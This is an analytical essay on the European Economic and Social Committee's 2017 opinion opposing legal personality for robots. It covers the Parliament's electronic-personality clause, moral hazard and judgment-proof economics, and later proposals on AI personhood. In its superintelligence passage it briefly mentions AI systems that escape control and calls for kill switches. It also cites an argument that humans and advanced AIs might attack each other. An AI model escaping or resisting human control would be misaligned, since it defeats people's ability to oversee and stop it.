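# The European Economic and Social Committee's 2017 opinion against legal personality for robots

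## The proposal for electronic personality and the Committee that answered it

On 31 May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of the European Union, adopted an opinion on artificial intelligence that rejected any kind of legal personality for robots or AI systems. The Committee's main reason was that makers would take less care in building machines if they no longer had to pay for the harm those machines did. People who follow European AI policy remember the opinion for that argument and for the phrase "human-in-command", the Committee's name for the principle that machines remain machines and people decide whether, when and how to use them.

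The 1957 Treaty of Rome created the EESC so that employers, unions and other organised interests could be heard before politicians voted. In 2017 it had 350 members. National governments nominate members, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, appoints them for five-year terms. Each member belongs to the Employers' group, the Workers' group or a third group, called Various Interests in 2017, which includes farmers, consumer bodies, small firms and environmental campaigners.

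EU institutions must consult the Committee on many kinds of bill. The Committee can also issue own-initiative opinions, which no other institution has requested, on subjects it chooses. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the text and steers it to a vote. The Committee can then publish the opinion and argue for it, but it cannot propose, amend or block laws, and the European Commission does not have to act on its opinions. The rapporteur on artificial intelligence was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer in the Workers' Group.

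### Four terms

The dispute over robots borrows its vocabulary from ordinary law and economics.

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties in one's own name. Humans have it because they are human, and the law also grants it to companies, so a tenant can owe rent to a property company without owing anything to its employees.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. When a new kettle with bad wiring burns its buyer, the buyer must prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn, but not that anyone at the factory was careless.

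Limited liability means that a company's owners normally lose only what they invested when the company cannot pay its debts. If someone invests €5,000 in a friend's restaurant company and it fails with debts of €200,000, they lose the €5,000. The suppliers and the bank lose whatever the company cannot pay them.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. A driver with full cover on a hire car might squeeze it into a parking space they would avoid with their own. Limited liability invites moral hazard because it moves part of a possible loss away from the people who could have prevented it. Societies accept this in companies because they want people to invest.

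### Who pays when the machine has learned for itself

Suppose a care robot leaves the factory in good order, spends a year adapting to one household, and then injures the person it looks after by doing something nobody programmed or could have predicted. The owner followed the manual. If the victim has to show that someone was careless, they may be unable to, because it's possible that nobody was.

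In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution adopted on 16 February 2017, members of the European Parliament doubted that existing liability rules would reliably identify who should pay when a robot that learns from its own experience causes harm, because such a robot will behave somewhat unpredictably. Existing rules, they wrote, cover cases where someone can trace the robot's act to a particular manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, victims have less to prove, but they must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Members raised a parallel problem for contracts, where machines might choose their counterparties and negotiate terms themselves.

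This gap was smaller than the preamble suggests. In the same passage, the Parliament accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could already be strictly liable for what a robot does. Its legal affairs committee had also commissioned a study of the draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois in France. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) thought the 1985 directive could apply to a producer who gave customers too little warning of the dangers or whose safety systems were deficient, and that some harm from a robot's new abilities would count as caused by a defect on that basis. She agreed that learning machines would make causes harder to establish, as did the resolution's own rapporteur, Mady Delvaux. In *Standardising the Rights of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Delvaux wrote that as autonomy grows, it becomes harder to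 connect the user's command with the robot's behaviour, "but this connection always exists". On that view, much of the difficulty was that a victim might be unable to prove who was behind the robot's behaviour.

### What the Parliament asked for

In the resolution, the Parliament asked the Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose legislation on the legal questions that robotics and AI would foreseeably raise over the next 10 to 15 years. According to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), the Commission did not have to follow the recommendations but had to state its reasons if it refused.

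The resolution left the basic rule of liability open. It asked the Commission to compare strict liability with a risk management approach, which focuses on the person best able to minimise the risk and deal with its consequences rather than the person who acted negligently. Once the responsible parties were known, each should be liable in proportion to the instructions they had given the robot and to its degree of autonomy. The resolution also said that, at least for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

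Electronic personality appears three paragraphs later, in paragraph 59, as the last of six options that the Commission was to "explore, analyse and consider" when assessing the impact of a future law. Most of the other options concern money. Under 59(a), producers or owners of certain categories of robot would have to buy insurance, as car owners do. Under 59(b), a compensation fund would supplement the insurance and do more than compensate for damage the insurance didn't cover. Under 59(d), the Commission would decide whether to have one general fund or a separate fund for each category of robot, and whether contributions would be a single fee at the point of sale or regular payments over the robot's life. Under 59(e), each robot would carry a registration number, so that anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, who paid into the fund and the limits of the fund's liability for property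 damage.

Option 59(c) would let the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user "benefit from limited liability" if they contributed to a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance. This would openly cap what they owe, which critics feared electronic personality would do indirectly, without making any robot a legal person. Paragraph 52 limits the option somewhat. In it, the Parliament insisted that a future law should not restrict the type or extent of damages merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm, except in cases of damage to property. A cap on compensation for personal injury would therefore be hard to reconcile with the rest of the resolution, but a cap for property damage would not.

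The last option, 59(f), is a special legal status for robots "in the long run". At least the most advanced autonomous robots could become electronic persons and would themselves owe compensation for the damage they caused. The status might also apply wherever robots make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently. This is less exotic than it sounds, because under the earlier options a registered robot with its own fund and a published limit on what the fund will pay would already look much like a small company. Option 59(f) would also allow the robot itself to be sued.

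### Delvaux's case

Delvaux, a former teacher from the Luxembourg Socialist party, became a state secretary for health and social security in 1989, according to the biography in ITU's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres*. In an interview for Robohub's *The Robot Economy* (2016), she said that she had known nothing about robots before she began work on the proposal, that she disliked science fiction, and that she personally believed in keeping a human in the loop. She added that many of the liability issues were not yet urgent but might be in 10 or 15 years.

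In a January 2017 interview, published in English as EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots*, Delvaux argued that self-learning robots would need different solutions, and that one could be a limited "e-personality", at least for compensation. She compared it to the status companies already have, and added that "it is not for tomorrow". For robots already on the market or due within 10 to 15 years, she saw two options. The manufacturer, who was "best placed to limit the damage", could be strictly liable, or robots could be tested before sale, with all the parties sharing the cost of compensation. She also wanted compulsory insurance, at least for big robots. In her own article, she proposed dealing first with self-driving cars and drones and turning to e-personality "only later, in a second step", without giving robots the same rights as humans.

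The argument relies mainly on the comparison with companies, which is only half convincing. A company can pay its creditors because investors have put money into it and because it earns more. A robot has nothing unless somebody funds or insures it. Electronic personality would therefore compensate a victim only together with the insurance and the fund in the earlier options, and it is unclear what the personality would add once those exist. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian member of Delvaux's group, argued in the explanations of vote that the European Parliament (2017) published that the status would make it easier to compensate victims "when human responsibility cannot be fully attributed". The injured person would claim against the robot and would not have to establish which programmer, owner or supplier was responsible. But a fund that paid any victim of a registered robot would also remove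 that need.

### The objection from the Parliament's own study

Nevejans had reached much the same conclusion in October 2016, four months before the vote. She wrote that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would be "far more effective" at compensating victims than making the robot a person. She recommended that the Parliament drop the idea, which she called "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

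Her central argument begins with companies, which can act in law only because humans act on their behalf. If a human acted for a robot in the same way, the electronic person would be an elaborate fiction that achieved nothing, since that human could answer for the robot directly. If no human did, the law would be treating a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own as an independent legal actor, which she considered impossible at the time and probably for a long time to come.

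The first half of this argument is too hasty. A company also has humans behind it, yet its legal personality is useful because it separates the company's debts from theirs. An electronic person could do that too. Nevejans did not really address whether it should. Her chapter against personality does not argue that makers would grow careless if the robot were liable for the damage.

She also warned that legal personhood would give robots rights as well as duties. Could a farm robot then demand leave, she asked, or a care robot demand a salary before looking after an elderly patient? She argued that nobody would buy such machines, and feared that the new category would blur the line between humans and things and eventually demote humans to the rank of machines.

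Nevejans was criticizing the draft of May 2016, which went further than the text the Parliament later adopted. The draft, which she quotes, would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations". The text adopted in February 2017 omitted the rights, kept the duty to repair damage, and added the words "in the long run" and "possibly". Much of what she criticized with her examples about leave and wages was therefore gone, but her point about insurance still applied in full.

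A less noticed change concerned other parties' responsibility for a robot. Under the draft, the greater a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". A developer could have read that as a reward for building machines that nobody fully directs. The adopted version reverses this for at least one party, the robot's trainer, whose responsibility increases with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training.

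### The debate and the vote

Delvaux opened the plenary debate on 15 February by telling members that robots are not human and that nobody proposed to treat them as such. Her speech, printed in the Hungarian edition of the European Parliament's verbatim record, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), did not mention electronic personality. She spoke of strict liability and risk management, and said the essential thing was that victims receive compensation.

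Other speakers criticised the clause directly. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, dismissed electronic persons as "pure science fiction". Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, objected to both electronic personality and strict liability, arguing that they would shift all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers and leave users with none. Pavel Svoboda, a Czech Christian Democrat on the legal affairs committee, backed the report as a whole but thought a special status for robots went too far beyond the foreseeable future.

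Two members came close to the argument the EESC made that May. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, wanted to close any loophole that might give a car legal personality and let its manufacturer escape liability. Gilles Lebreton, of the French far right, said the status would relieve makers and users of all responsibility, to the delight of powerful lobbies. He said the report should have proposed only compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund. Both men discussed who would escape paying, but not how escaping liability would affect makers' behavior.

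Carlos Moedas, then the commissioner for research, welcomed the report on the Commission's behalf but said that the Commission would need broader consultation and in-depth analysis before it drew conclusions about legislation. The Commission was already consulting on liability for autonomous systems and evaluating the product liability directive.

The Parliament adopted the resolution the next day. Its press release, the European Parliament's *Roboty i sztuczna inteligencja* (2017) in the Polish edition, gives 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The summary in its legislative database, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The 396 to 123 result is safer to cite because the press office issued it on the day of the vote and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reported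 the same figures. Delvaux was bitter about the handling of jobs, not robots' legal status. She complained that a coalition of liberals, Christian Democrats and conservatives had refused an open debate about the effects on employment. The Parliament rejected the call to consider a universal basic income but kept electronic personality in the resolution.

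## What the opinion of May 2017 said

On 22 September 2016, almost five months before the Parliament voted, the Committee decided to draft an opinion. At that point, electronic personality appeared only in Delvaux's draft report. The Committee chose a much wider subject, the effects of AI on the single market, production, consumption, employment and society, so most of the opinion is not a reply to the Parliament.

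The EU published the opinion in its Official Journal on 31 August 2017. The Polish edition, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), has nine pages and 69 numbered paragraphs. The Committee lists 11 areas in which AI raises concerns for society: ethics, safety, privacy, transparency, work, education and skills, inequality and inclusion, law and regulation, governance and democracy, warfare, and superintelligence. It discusses legal personality under law and regulation, in most of paragraph 3.33, and in part of paragraph 1.12, among the conclusions at the front. The first measure it recommends is human-in-command, which is not one of the 11 areas but comes up again under work, education and superintelligence.

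### From draft to vote

The Committee's section for the single market, production and consumption approved the opinion on 4 May 2017. The full assembly adopted it on 31 May by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. About half of the Committee's 350 members took part in the vote.

The result was lopsided, although the debate was expected to be contentious. On the morning of the vote or shortly before it, Perlongo (2017), in *Livestream*, told Robohub's readers that the Committee would "express conflicting views on certain issues", especially on legal personality for robots. Perlongo may have meant that members disagreed with one another, or that the Committee's view conflicted with the Parliament's. The vote fits the second reading better, but members were voting on the whole opinion, and someone who disliked the clause on legal personality could easily have voted for the text because of what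 it said about jobs or privacy. The count is therefore weak evidence of what members thought about robots as legal persons.

### The argument about producers

Paragraph 3.33 begins with the question of who is liable when an AI system, such as a care robot, causes harm, especially if the system keeps learning after it enters service. The Committee notes that the Parliament had proposed, among other things, exploring an "e-personality" for robots. The Committee opposes any form of legal personality for robots and AI systems, on the grounds that this would create an unacceptable moral hazard.

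The EESC argues that liability law has preventive and corrective effects on producers. A firm that must pay for the harm its machines cause has a reason to prevent that harm and, after an accident, to fix whatever went wrong. If the law makes the robot liable instead, the producer no longer bears the risk, and both effects may disappear.

A firm that sells delivery robots might know that their brakes sometimes fail on wet cobbles, and that a better brake would cost €40 per robot. If the firm expects to pay damages whenever a robot injures someone, it will probably fit the better brake. If the robot itself is liable instead, the firm can save the €40 and risks little except its reputation.

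The word "corrective" is slightly ambiguous, but it probably refers to correcting producers' behaviour rather than compensating victims. The Committee expects the corrective effect to disappear because the producer stops bearing the risk, and somebody else could still compensate the victim. The ambiguity also appears in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a short paper that restated the EESC's position in English in January 2019. It says that legal personality "would hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law", where "remedial" could refer to compensation.

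The Committee is also inconsistent about the strength of its claim. It writes in paragraph 3.33, the fuller statement of the argument, that the effect of liability law *may* disappear, but in paragraph 1.12 that personality *would* undermine it. It cites no evidence for either version, such as an industry whose producers took less care after the law moved liability elsewhere. That is normal for a short advisory text, but the Committee still rejects all forms of legal personality because of an effect it describes in paragraph 3.33 only as possible.

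In paragraph 1.12 the Committee also sees moral hazard in both the development and the use of AI, whereas in 3.33 it discusses only the producer. If the robot would owe the damages, an owner might, for example, skip its annual service or send it out in weather it can't handle. Kallas had raised the worry about users in the Parliament's debate, but the Committee doesn't develop it.

### Abuse, and the comparison with companies

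The Committee also objects, in a single sentence, that people could misuse or abuse the new legal form. It gives no example, but presumably it had in mind something like a company that registers its most dangerous machines as electronic persons, gives them almost no money and leaves victims to sue them. This is worse than moral hazard because the company deliberately avoids paying for accidents, rather than just taking less care to prevent them.

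Delvaux had relied on a comparison with companies. The Committee considers the comparison with limited liability unjustified because a natural person (the legal term for a human being) is always ultimately responsible in a company.

This could mean that humans run every company, so a court can pursue a director who behaves badly. It could also mean that humans eventually pay what the company owes, which is hard to reconcile with limited liability. A later remark by Muller favours the first reading. *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (Solal, 2018) reports that she considered criminal liability for machines absurd and said that "there will always be a natural person to pursue". But she was speaking about criminal law, where the court needs someone to punish. A victim claiming compensation needs someone who can pay, and the person a court can pursue may not be able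 to.

### No claim about machine minds

The Committee's whole argument is about incentives. It doesn't take up Nevejans's objections about consciousness and robot rights. The closest it comes is a remark, in the passage on ethics, that AI systems at the time had no built-in ethical values and that humans must supply them.

This makes the argument hard to reject, even for someone who comes to believe that a care robot can suffer. They would still have to explain why its manufacturer should stop paying compensation to the people it injures. But the argument also supports less than the Committee concluded. The Committee opposed legal personality in every form, yet its reasoning about producers gives lawmakers no reason to avoid granting a robot some legal protection against cruelty while leaving its maker's liability unchanged.

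### The entity that cannot pay

The opinion also mentions moral hazard in paragraph 3.31, in a passage about sharing the gains from AI. The Committee had just listed several proposals, including a tax on AI, an AI dividend, ownership of AI systems shared between workers and employers, and an unconditional basic income. It wanted research into all of them, and thought policymakers would have to balance them against the possible burden on AI that serves people. It added that policymakers must eliminate the moral hazard of shifting responsibility for AI systems onto an entity that nobody could effectively hold liable.

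The warning is oddly placed, because the Committee doesn't explain what it has to do with taxes or dividends and doesn't mention legal personality until two paragraphs later. But the sentence describes the danger more precisely than paragraph 3.33 does. Here the danger lies in making an entity responsible when it can't effectively be held to account for the harm. That is plainly true of a robot with an empty bank account, but it may not be true, at least for the victim, of a robot with a large, permanently funded insurance policy.

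Paragraph 3.33 does not make this distinction, and the Committee would presumably reply that an insured robot's producer might still become careless. Whether it would depends on who pays for the insurance and whether the premium rises when the producer's robots hurt people, neither of which the Committee discusses.

### What the Committee wanted instead

The Committee left open whether existing law could already handle learning machines. It wanted to first examine how well national and EU legislation, regulation and case law settled who is liable, and it named product liability, liability based on risk (in effect, strict liability) and a party's own fault. It would consider which new legal solutions were desirable only if existing law proved unsatisfactory.

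This order of work is cautious. The Committee did not choose between strict liability and the Parliament's alternative, risk management, and it did not comment on compulsory insurance, compensation funds or a register of robots.

More surprisingly, the opinion does not mention option 59(c), which would cap liability for manufacturers that paid into a fund. The Committee opposed electronic personality because it thought producers would become careless if they expected to pay less, and that argument applies more clearly to the cap than to anything else on the Parliament's list.

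The check on liability law was part of a larger review of EU law, which the EESC wanted done quickly and decisively and offered to take part in. In June 2016 STOA, the Parliament's panel for assessing science and technology, had identified six areas in which robotics and AI might require changes to EU law: transport, systems with both civilian and military uses, civil liberties, safety, health and energy. The panel counted as many as 39 regulations, directives, declarations and communications that might need revision. The EESC also wanted lawmakers to understand clearly what AI could and could not yet do, and what it would probably be able to do in the short, medium and long term.

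The Committee wanted to put pressure on producers through safety requirements as well as liability. In paragraph 3.8 it argued that AI systems should enter service only if they meet specific safety requirements, which policymakers, AI and safety specialists, companies and civil society groups should set together. These would cover the system itself, such as its reliability and resistance to hackers, as well as its behaviour in the world, including in unforeseen situations, and the effect of continued learning after it enters service.

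In the press release on the EESC's opinion, *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller compared the European standards she wanted to those "we now have for food and household appliances". Under such standards, the firm with the bad brakes would have faced a safety check before it sold any robots, whatever the law on damages. The moral hazard argument is easier to accept if that check fails or misses the fault, since liability would then be the firm's main remaining reason to be careful.

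### Human-in-command

The press release does not mention legal personality. Its title and its first quotation from Muller are both about human-in-command, which suggests that the Committee most wanted the public to notice that idea.

In paragraph 1.6, the Committee recommends a human-in-command approach to AI, which it defines as one where development is responsible, safe and useful and where, as it put it in English in 2019, "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". Paragraph 3.42 repeats this almost word for word but covers the deployment of AI as well as its development.

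The repetition comes at the end of the passage on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Just before it, the Committee cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's fear that general AI, able to do any mental task a human can, would mean the end of humanity. It also mentions experts who want a kill switch or reset button for systems that escape control. The Committee considers the subject important but complains that discussion of superintelligence is overshadowing debate about the effects of AI already in use.

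Under work and education, human-in-command has the much more ordinary meaning that workers keep enough autonomy and control in their jobs. The Committee worried that employers could use AI to monitor their staff more closely, that algorithms were already allocating work without human involvement, and that people might lose important skills. It preferred what it called augmented intelligence, where a human works with a machine rather than being replaced by one, but thought this would go well only if workers helped develop the systems. In paragraph 3.25, it calls the result human-in-command and adds that workers should also find enough fulfilment and pleasure in their jobs. In paragraph 3.27, it asks that everyone learn from an early age to work with AI, so that they can keep this autonomy and control later. It considered education in ethics and privacy especially important.

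The influence of the Workers' Group is visible here. A warehouse worker may be able to switch off the headset that tells them which shelf to visit next and how many seconds they have to get there. But they are not in command of their work in the sense of paragraph 3.25, because they might lose their job for switching it off.

In the press release, Muller gave "human-in-command" a third meaning, which the EESC noted went beyond technical control. She said that humans should also decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". Her examples were whether people want AI to do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions, and whether they will accept AI that may endanger their safety, privacy or autonomy. On this view, somebody must decide whether an AI system should make medical decisions at all before a hospital uses it to make them, even if doctors can override the system at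 any moment. The beginnings of this idea are in paragraph 3.12 of the opinion, where the Committee asks for a decision on which choices people may hand over to AI and when a human should or must intervene.

The phrase "human-in-command" is attractive partly because it is so broad, and the "human" in it changes from case to case. For a runaway system it is whoever can reach the switch, in the warehouse it is the worker, and in Muller's explanation it is more or less society as a whole. These people may want different things. Voters might accept AI in hospitals, for example, while the nurses who have to work with it do not. The Committee's request that workers help design such systems partly addresses this, but it includes no rule for deciding who prevails and no test for whether people have kept control over a machine.

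The Committee also does not present its rejection of legal personality as a consequence of human-in-command, although "machines remain machines" sounds like a reason not to make them persons. The two positions are about different things. An electronic person could owe damages in its own name while its owner could still switch it off, and a robot with no legal status could still be impossible to stop.

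## Does the moral hazard argument hold?

The Committee's argument depends on who expects to pay for an accident and how much, so it is easy to try out with invented numbers. In this example, a robot has a 2% chance of having one accident in its working life, which would cost the victim €1,000,000. The maker can cut that chance to 0.5% by spending €10,000 on testing and better parts.

If the maker has to pay for all the harm, spending €10,000 on care is worthwhile because it cuts the maker's expected damages (the cost of the accident multiplied by its probability) by €15,000, from €20,000 to €5,000.

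Now suppose that the robot alone is liable. It owns a fund of €100,000, which the maker put up and gets back if there is no accident. The maker can lose €100,000 at most, and care reduces its expected loss by only €1,500. It therefore doesn't spend the €10,000 on care, and sells a robot four times as dangerous as it needed to be. After an accident, the victim collects a tenth of their loss.

This result depends on the size of the fund. Care pays for itself once the fund exceeds about €667,000, because 1.5% of that is €10,000. Compulsory insurance for the full €1,000,000 would also work if the insurer based the premium on the risk. Insurance would cost the maker €20,000 for the careless version and €5,000 for the careful one, so care would again save €15,000.

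| Who pays for the accident | What care saves the maker | Does the maker take care? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker, in full | €15,000 | Yes |
| The robot, from a €100,000 fund | €1,500 | No |
| The robot, from a €667,000 fund | About €10,000 | Break-even |
| An insurer that charges by risk | €15,000 | Yes |
| An insurer that charges everyone the same | Nothing | No |
| The robot's €100,000 fund, then the maker | €15,000 | Yes |

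The maker's incentive also depends on who pays into the fund. If the customer does, or if the maker pays a flat fee into a common pool at the point of sale (which the Parliament had considered), the maker loses nothing more when a robot causes harm. Even a very large fund would then compensate victims without giving the maker any reason to be careful, except that customers might pay more for a safer robot.

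### The judgment-proof problem

Economists studied this problem long before anyone proposed electronic persons. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed parties who cannot fully pay the damages they owe. He pointed out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000.

His later paper gives the model in its simplest form. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. Society does best when the injurer minimises *x + p(x)h*. But the injurer can lose only what they have, so they minimise *x + p(x)*min(*y*, *h*) instead. When *y* is smaller than *h*, they take too little care, and the poorer they are, the less they take. The 1986 paper shows that below some level of assets they take none.

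The Committee overlooked a second effect, which is that judgment-proof parties also take up too many dangerous activities. In the invented example, the careless robot causes €20,000 of expected harm, but its maker expects to lose only €2,000. A maker that earns €5,000 on each robot will sell it, although society as a whole would be better off if it didn't.

The problem's severity also depends on the liability rule. Shavell found it less severe under negligence, where a party that takes proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where care only makes a payout less likely. In the example, a careful maker would avoid the whole €20,000 risk under a negligence rule rather than three-quarters of it, and a fund of €500,000 would be enough to make care worthwhile. Strict liability needs a larger fund to produce the same care, which is slightly awkward for anyone who favours it because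 it is easier on victims.

Voluntary insurance won't solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. The state would have to require either insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) compared the two in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. An asset requirement keeps out the parties with the least to lose, but it also keeps out some whose activity does more good than harm. For example, a small firm with an excellent robot and €300,000 in the bank might be unable to sell it.

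Compulsory insurance generally works better, but only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. If they can't, cover makes people less careful. Shavell's example is a nuclear plant, where an insurer can easily check whether the utility has installed a safety device but may not know how well it trains its operators. A robot that keeps learning after it leaves the factory is probably hard to check, like the operators' training. An insurer could still learn something from accident records. With a thousand robots in use, the difference between about 20 accidents and about five would be obvious, but a start-up with 30 robots might have no accidents at either rate.

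### If the maker stays liable as well

Giving a robot legal personality doesn't have to release its maker from liability. An employee is a full legal person, yet the employer normally has to pay when the employee injures someone at work. Nothing in the Parliament's clause on electronic persons ended anyone else's liability. If the robot's fund pays the first €100,000 of compensation and the maker owes the rest, the maker has as much reason to take care as before.

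The reply is that makers would use the robot's status to argue that they owe nothing. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, gives the example of a self-driving car with legal personality. Its manufacturer could say that the car should pay, which would be "an empty formality if that 'person' owns nothing". Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, credits the point to a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. He fears that developers would program autonomy into their systems and then disclaim control of them.

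A legislature could block that defence with one sentence stating that the maker remains liable. But it is then hard to see what the robot's personality is for, since the victim could have sued the maker without it. The objection therefore refutes the Committee's claim that every form of personality creates moral hazard, but the status it leaves most supporters defending does little for victims.

### The comparison with companies

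The Committee's claim that a natural person is always ultimately responsible in a company is false if it means that somebody always pays. Shavell's example of a judgment-proof party is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because the company has only a hundred million to lose, and its shareholders would not owe the difference.

Companies can also split themselves up to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966, a pedestrian hit by a taxi alleged that the owner had divided his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, and that each cab carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000. The court held that this arrangement alone did not make the owner personally liable.

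Chesterman's view is closer to the Committee's. He argues that a company's decisions trace back to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to the people who built it. Courts can also make a company's owners pay, known as "piercing the corporate veil", when someone has used the company to commit fraud or injustice. But he accepts that company law already struggles with the moral hazard of limited liability, and he worries that a similar shield for AI would make this worse.

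That is a better argument than the Committee's. The maker of a robot is usually a company already, so electronic personality would add a second limit on liability to the one the company already has, and it is hard to see what further investment this would attract. The existing limit is also a reason not to expect too much from rejecting personality. In the invented example, €10,000 of testing would save a robot start-up with €400,000 in assets only €6,000, so the start-up would skip the testing even without a new legal form.

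### Many small entities and one shared model

Requiring each robot to hold capital seems a weaker solution when someone can create a great many of them. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, addresses this problem in a paper that the law professor Lawrence Solum highly recommended in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and separation of the entity's assets from its owner's. He examines when this grant is compatible with efficient care, and finds three features of AI entities that make that compatibility harder to achieve than for ordinary firms.

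AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them. Suppose someone owns 100 of the robots in the example and the law requires €100,000 of capital for each. In a single company, the robots share €10 million, which fully covers any ordinary accident, and taking care saves the owner about €15,000 per robot. In 100 separate companies, the total capital is the same, but each accident can cost the owner only €100,000, and the saving drops to €1,500 per robot. With three robots per company, the saving is still only about €4,400. Zucca likewise finds that entities of a few units each preserve most of the liability shield, and that capital requirements for each entity lose their effect.

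His second point is that many entities run on the same model. If one faulty update makes all 100 robots injure someone, the harm comes to €100 million, far more than the €10 million of capital can cover, however the owner has arranged it. Pooling the risk no longer helps, because it relies on most robots being fine when one fails. The model's developer is the firm best able to prevent such a failure, but Zucca argues that under current liability rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm caused by the model's defects.

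Zucca compares this to securitisation, where a lender bundles its loans and sells the risk to investors. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who hold the senior claims, except that they never agreed to buy those claims and cannot price them. For the developer to take efficient care, it would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the firms using its model cannot pay. If nobody can observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full harm. Lenders must keep at least 5% of the risk in a securitisation. Zucca notes that this rule has a different purpose, but the share it requires is far below what he thinks AI would need. In the example, €90 million would go unpaid, and a developer that kept 5% of that would owe €4.5 million.

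The third problem is with capital rules. Insurance regulation sets a 99.5% standard, which requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. Suppose the shared failure has a 0.4% chance of happening in a given year. A firm could meet the standard without setting anything aside for it, and a developer that cut the chance to 0.1% would not be rewarded with lower capital requirements. Zucca concludes that such rules can leave the prevention of rare, shared failures almost entirely unrewarded.

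He does not conclude that the law must refuse personhood. He thinks limited liability for AI entities can work if the law adds up liability across all entities under common control, if developers are liable for harm from defects in their models and hold the capital to pay for it, and if regulators judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency.

This is the most useful defence of the Committee's worry so far, even though it contradicts the Committee's conclusion. The result is theoretical, with no data on how real developers behave, and the taxi case shows that owners were splitting up businesses long before AI. But a taxi owner had to buy cabs and hire drivers, while a software agent might not need to do either, and it might not need a new law to get started. According to *Human Indignity* (2018), the legal scholar Shawn Bayern had argued that existing US law already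 lets someone put an algorithm in charge of a limited liability company, and that the algorithm could then form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them.

Zucca also shifts attention from the robot's manufacturer to the developer of the model inside it. The Committee wrote about producers as if one firm made both. When the two are separate firms, making the manufacturer fully liable may do little to change how carefully the developer trains its model.

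### Personality for other reasons

Some authors favour AI personality for reasons other than compensation. Writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law would trap humans and advanced AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AIs the basic private-law rights that companies have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. The two sides could then trade, which would give each a reason not to attack the other.

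The Committee's argument barely applies to this proposal, because an AI could own property and sue people while its developer remained liable for everything it did. The developer might object to paying for harm caused by an agent that has its own money, and a legislature might agree, but limiting the developer's liability would be a separate decision.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart, conferring only the pieces that solve a particular problem. One of its examples is creating a target "individual" that someone can sanction when an AI makes contracts. But a sanction improves behaviour only if it hurts whoever can change that behaviour. Taking money from an AI might change how the AI behaves if it cares about keeping the money, but that would not make the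 maker fit better brakes.

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish fictional persons from natural persons. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, to organise liability among people, while it recognises humans as natural persons because of what they are. Alexander and colleagues think that treating some future AI systems as mere objects could make the law incoherent, for example if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance. The Committee's incentive argument is aimed only at fictional personality.

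The two kinds also differ in how easily the state can take them back. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) accepts that there could be AI-run corporations because governments can dissolve the corporations they create, whereas no state may revoke a natural person's fundamental rights. Dissolving a company stops it from causing more harm but does nothing for a victim whose claim exceeds its assets.

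Chesterman argues that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. He sees no legal obstacle, since states have already recognised temples in India and a river in New Zealand as legal persons. He also sees little need, because electronic agents already conclude trades for people without being persons, and the law treats their errors as the user's. He would instead strengthen existing liability with traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for potential harm. If AI systems did need company structures, he would accept them as long as any limit on liability was transparent and followed the usual rules for companies, a position fairly close to Zucca's in practice.

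### Argentina's bill

No country appears to have properly tested the argument. Saudi Arabia made the humanoid robot Sophia a citizen in 2017, but Chesterman calls that a publicity stunt. The closest case is in Argentina, where President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to replace the general companies law. Pessarini (2026), in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, describes two new legal forms in the bill. The automated company needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation, and the decentralised autonomous organisation depends on a software protocol for its governance and operation.

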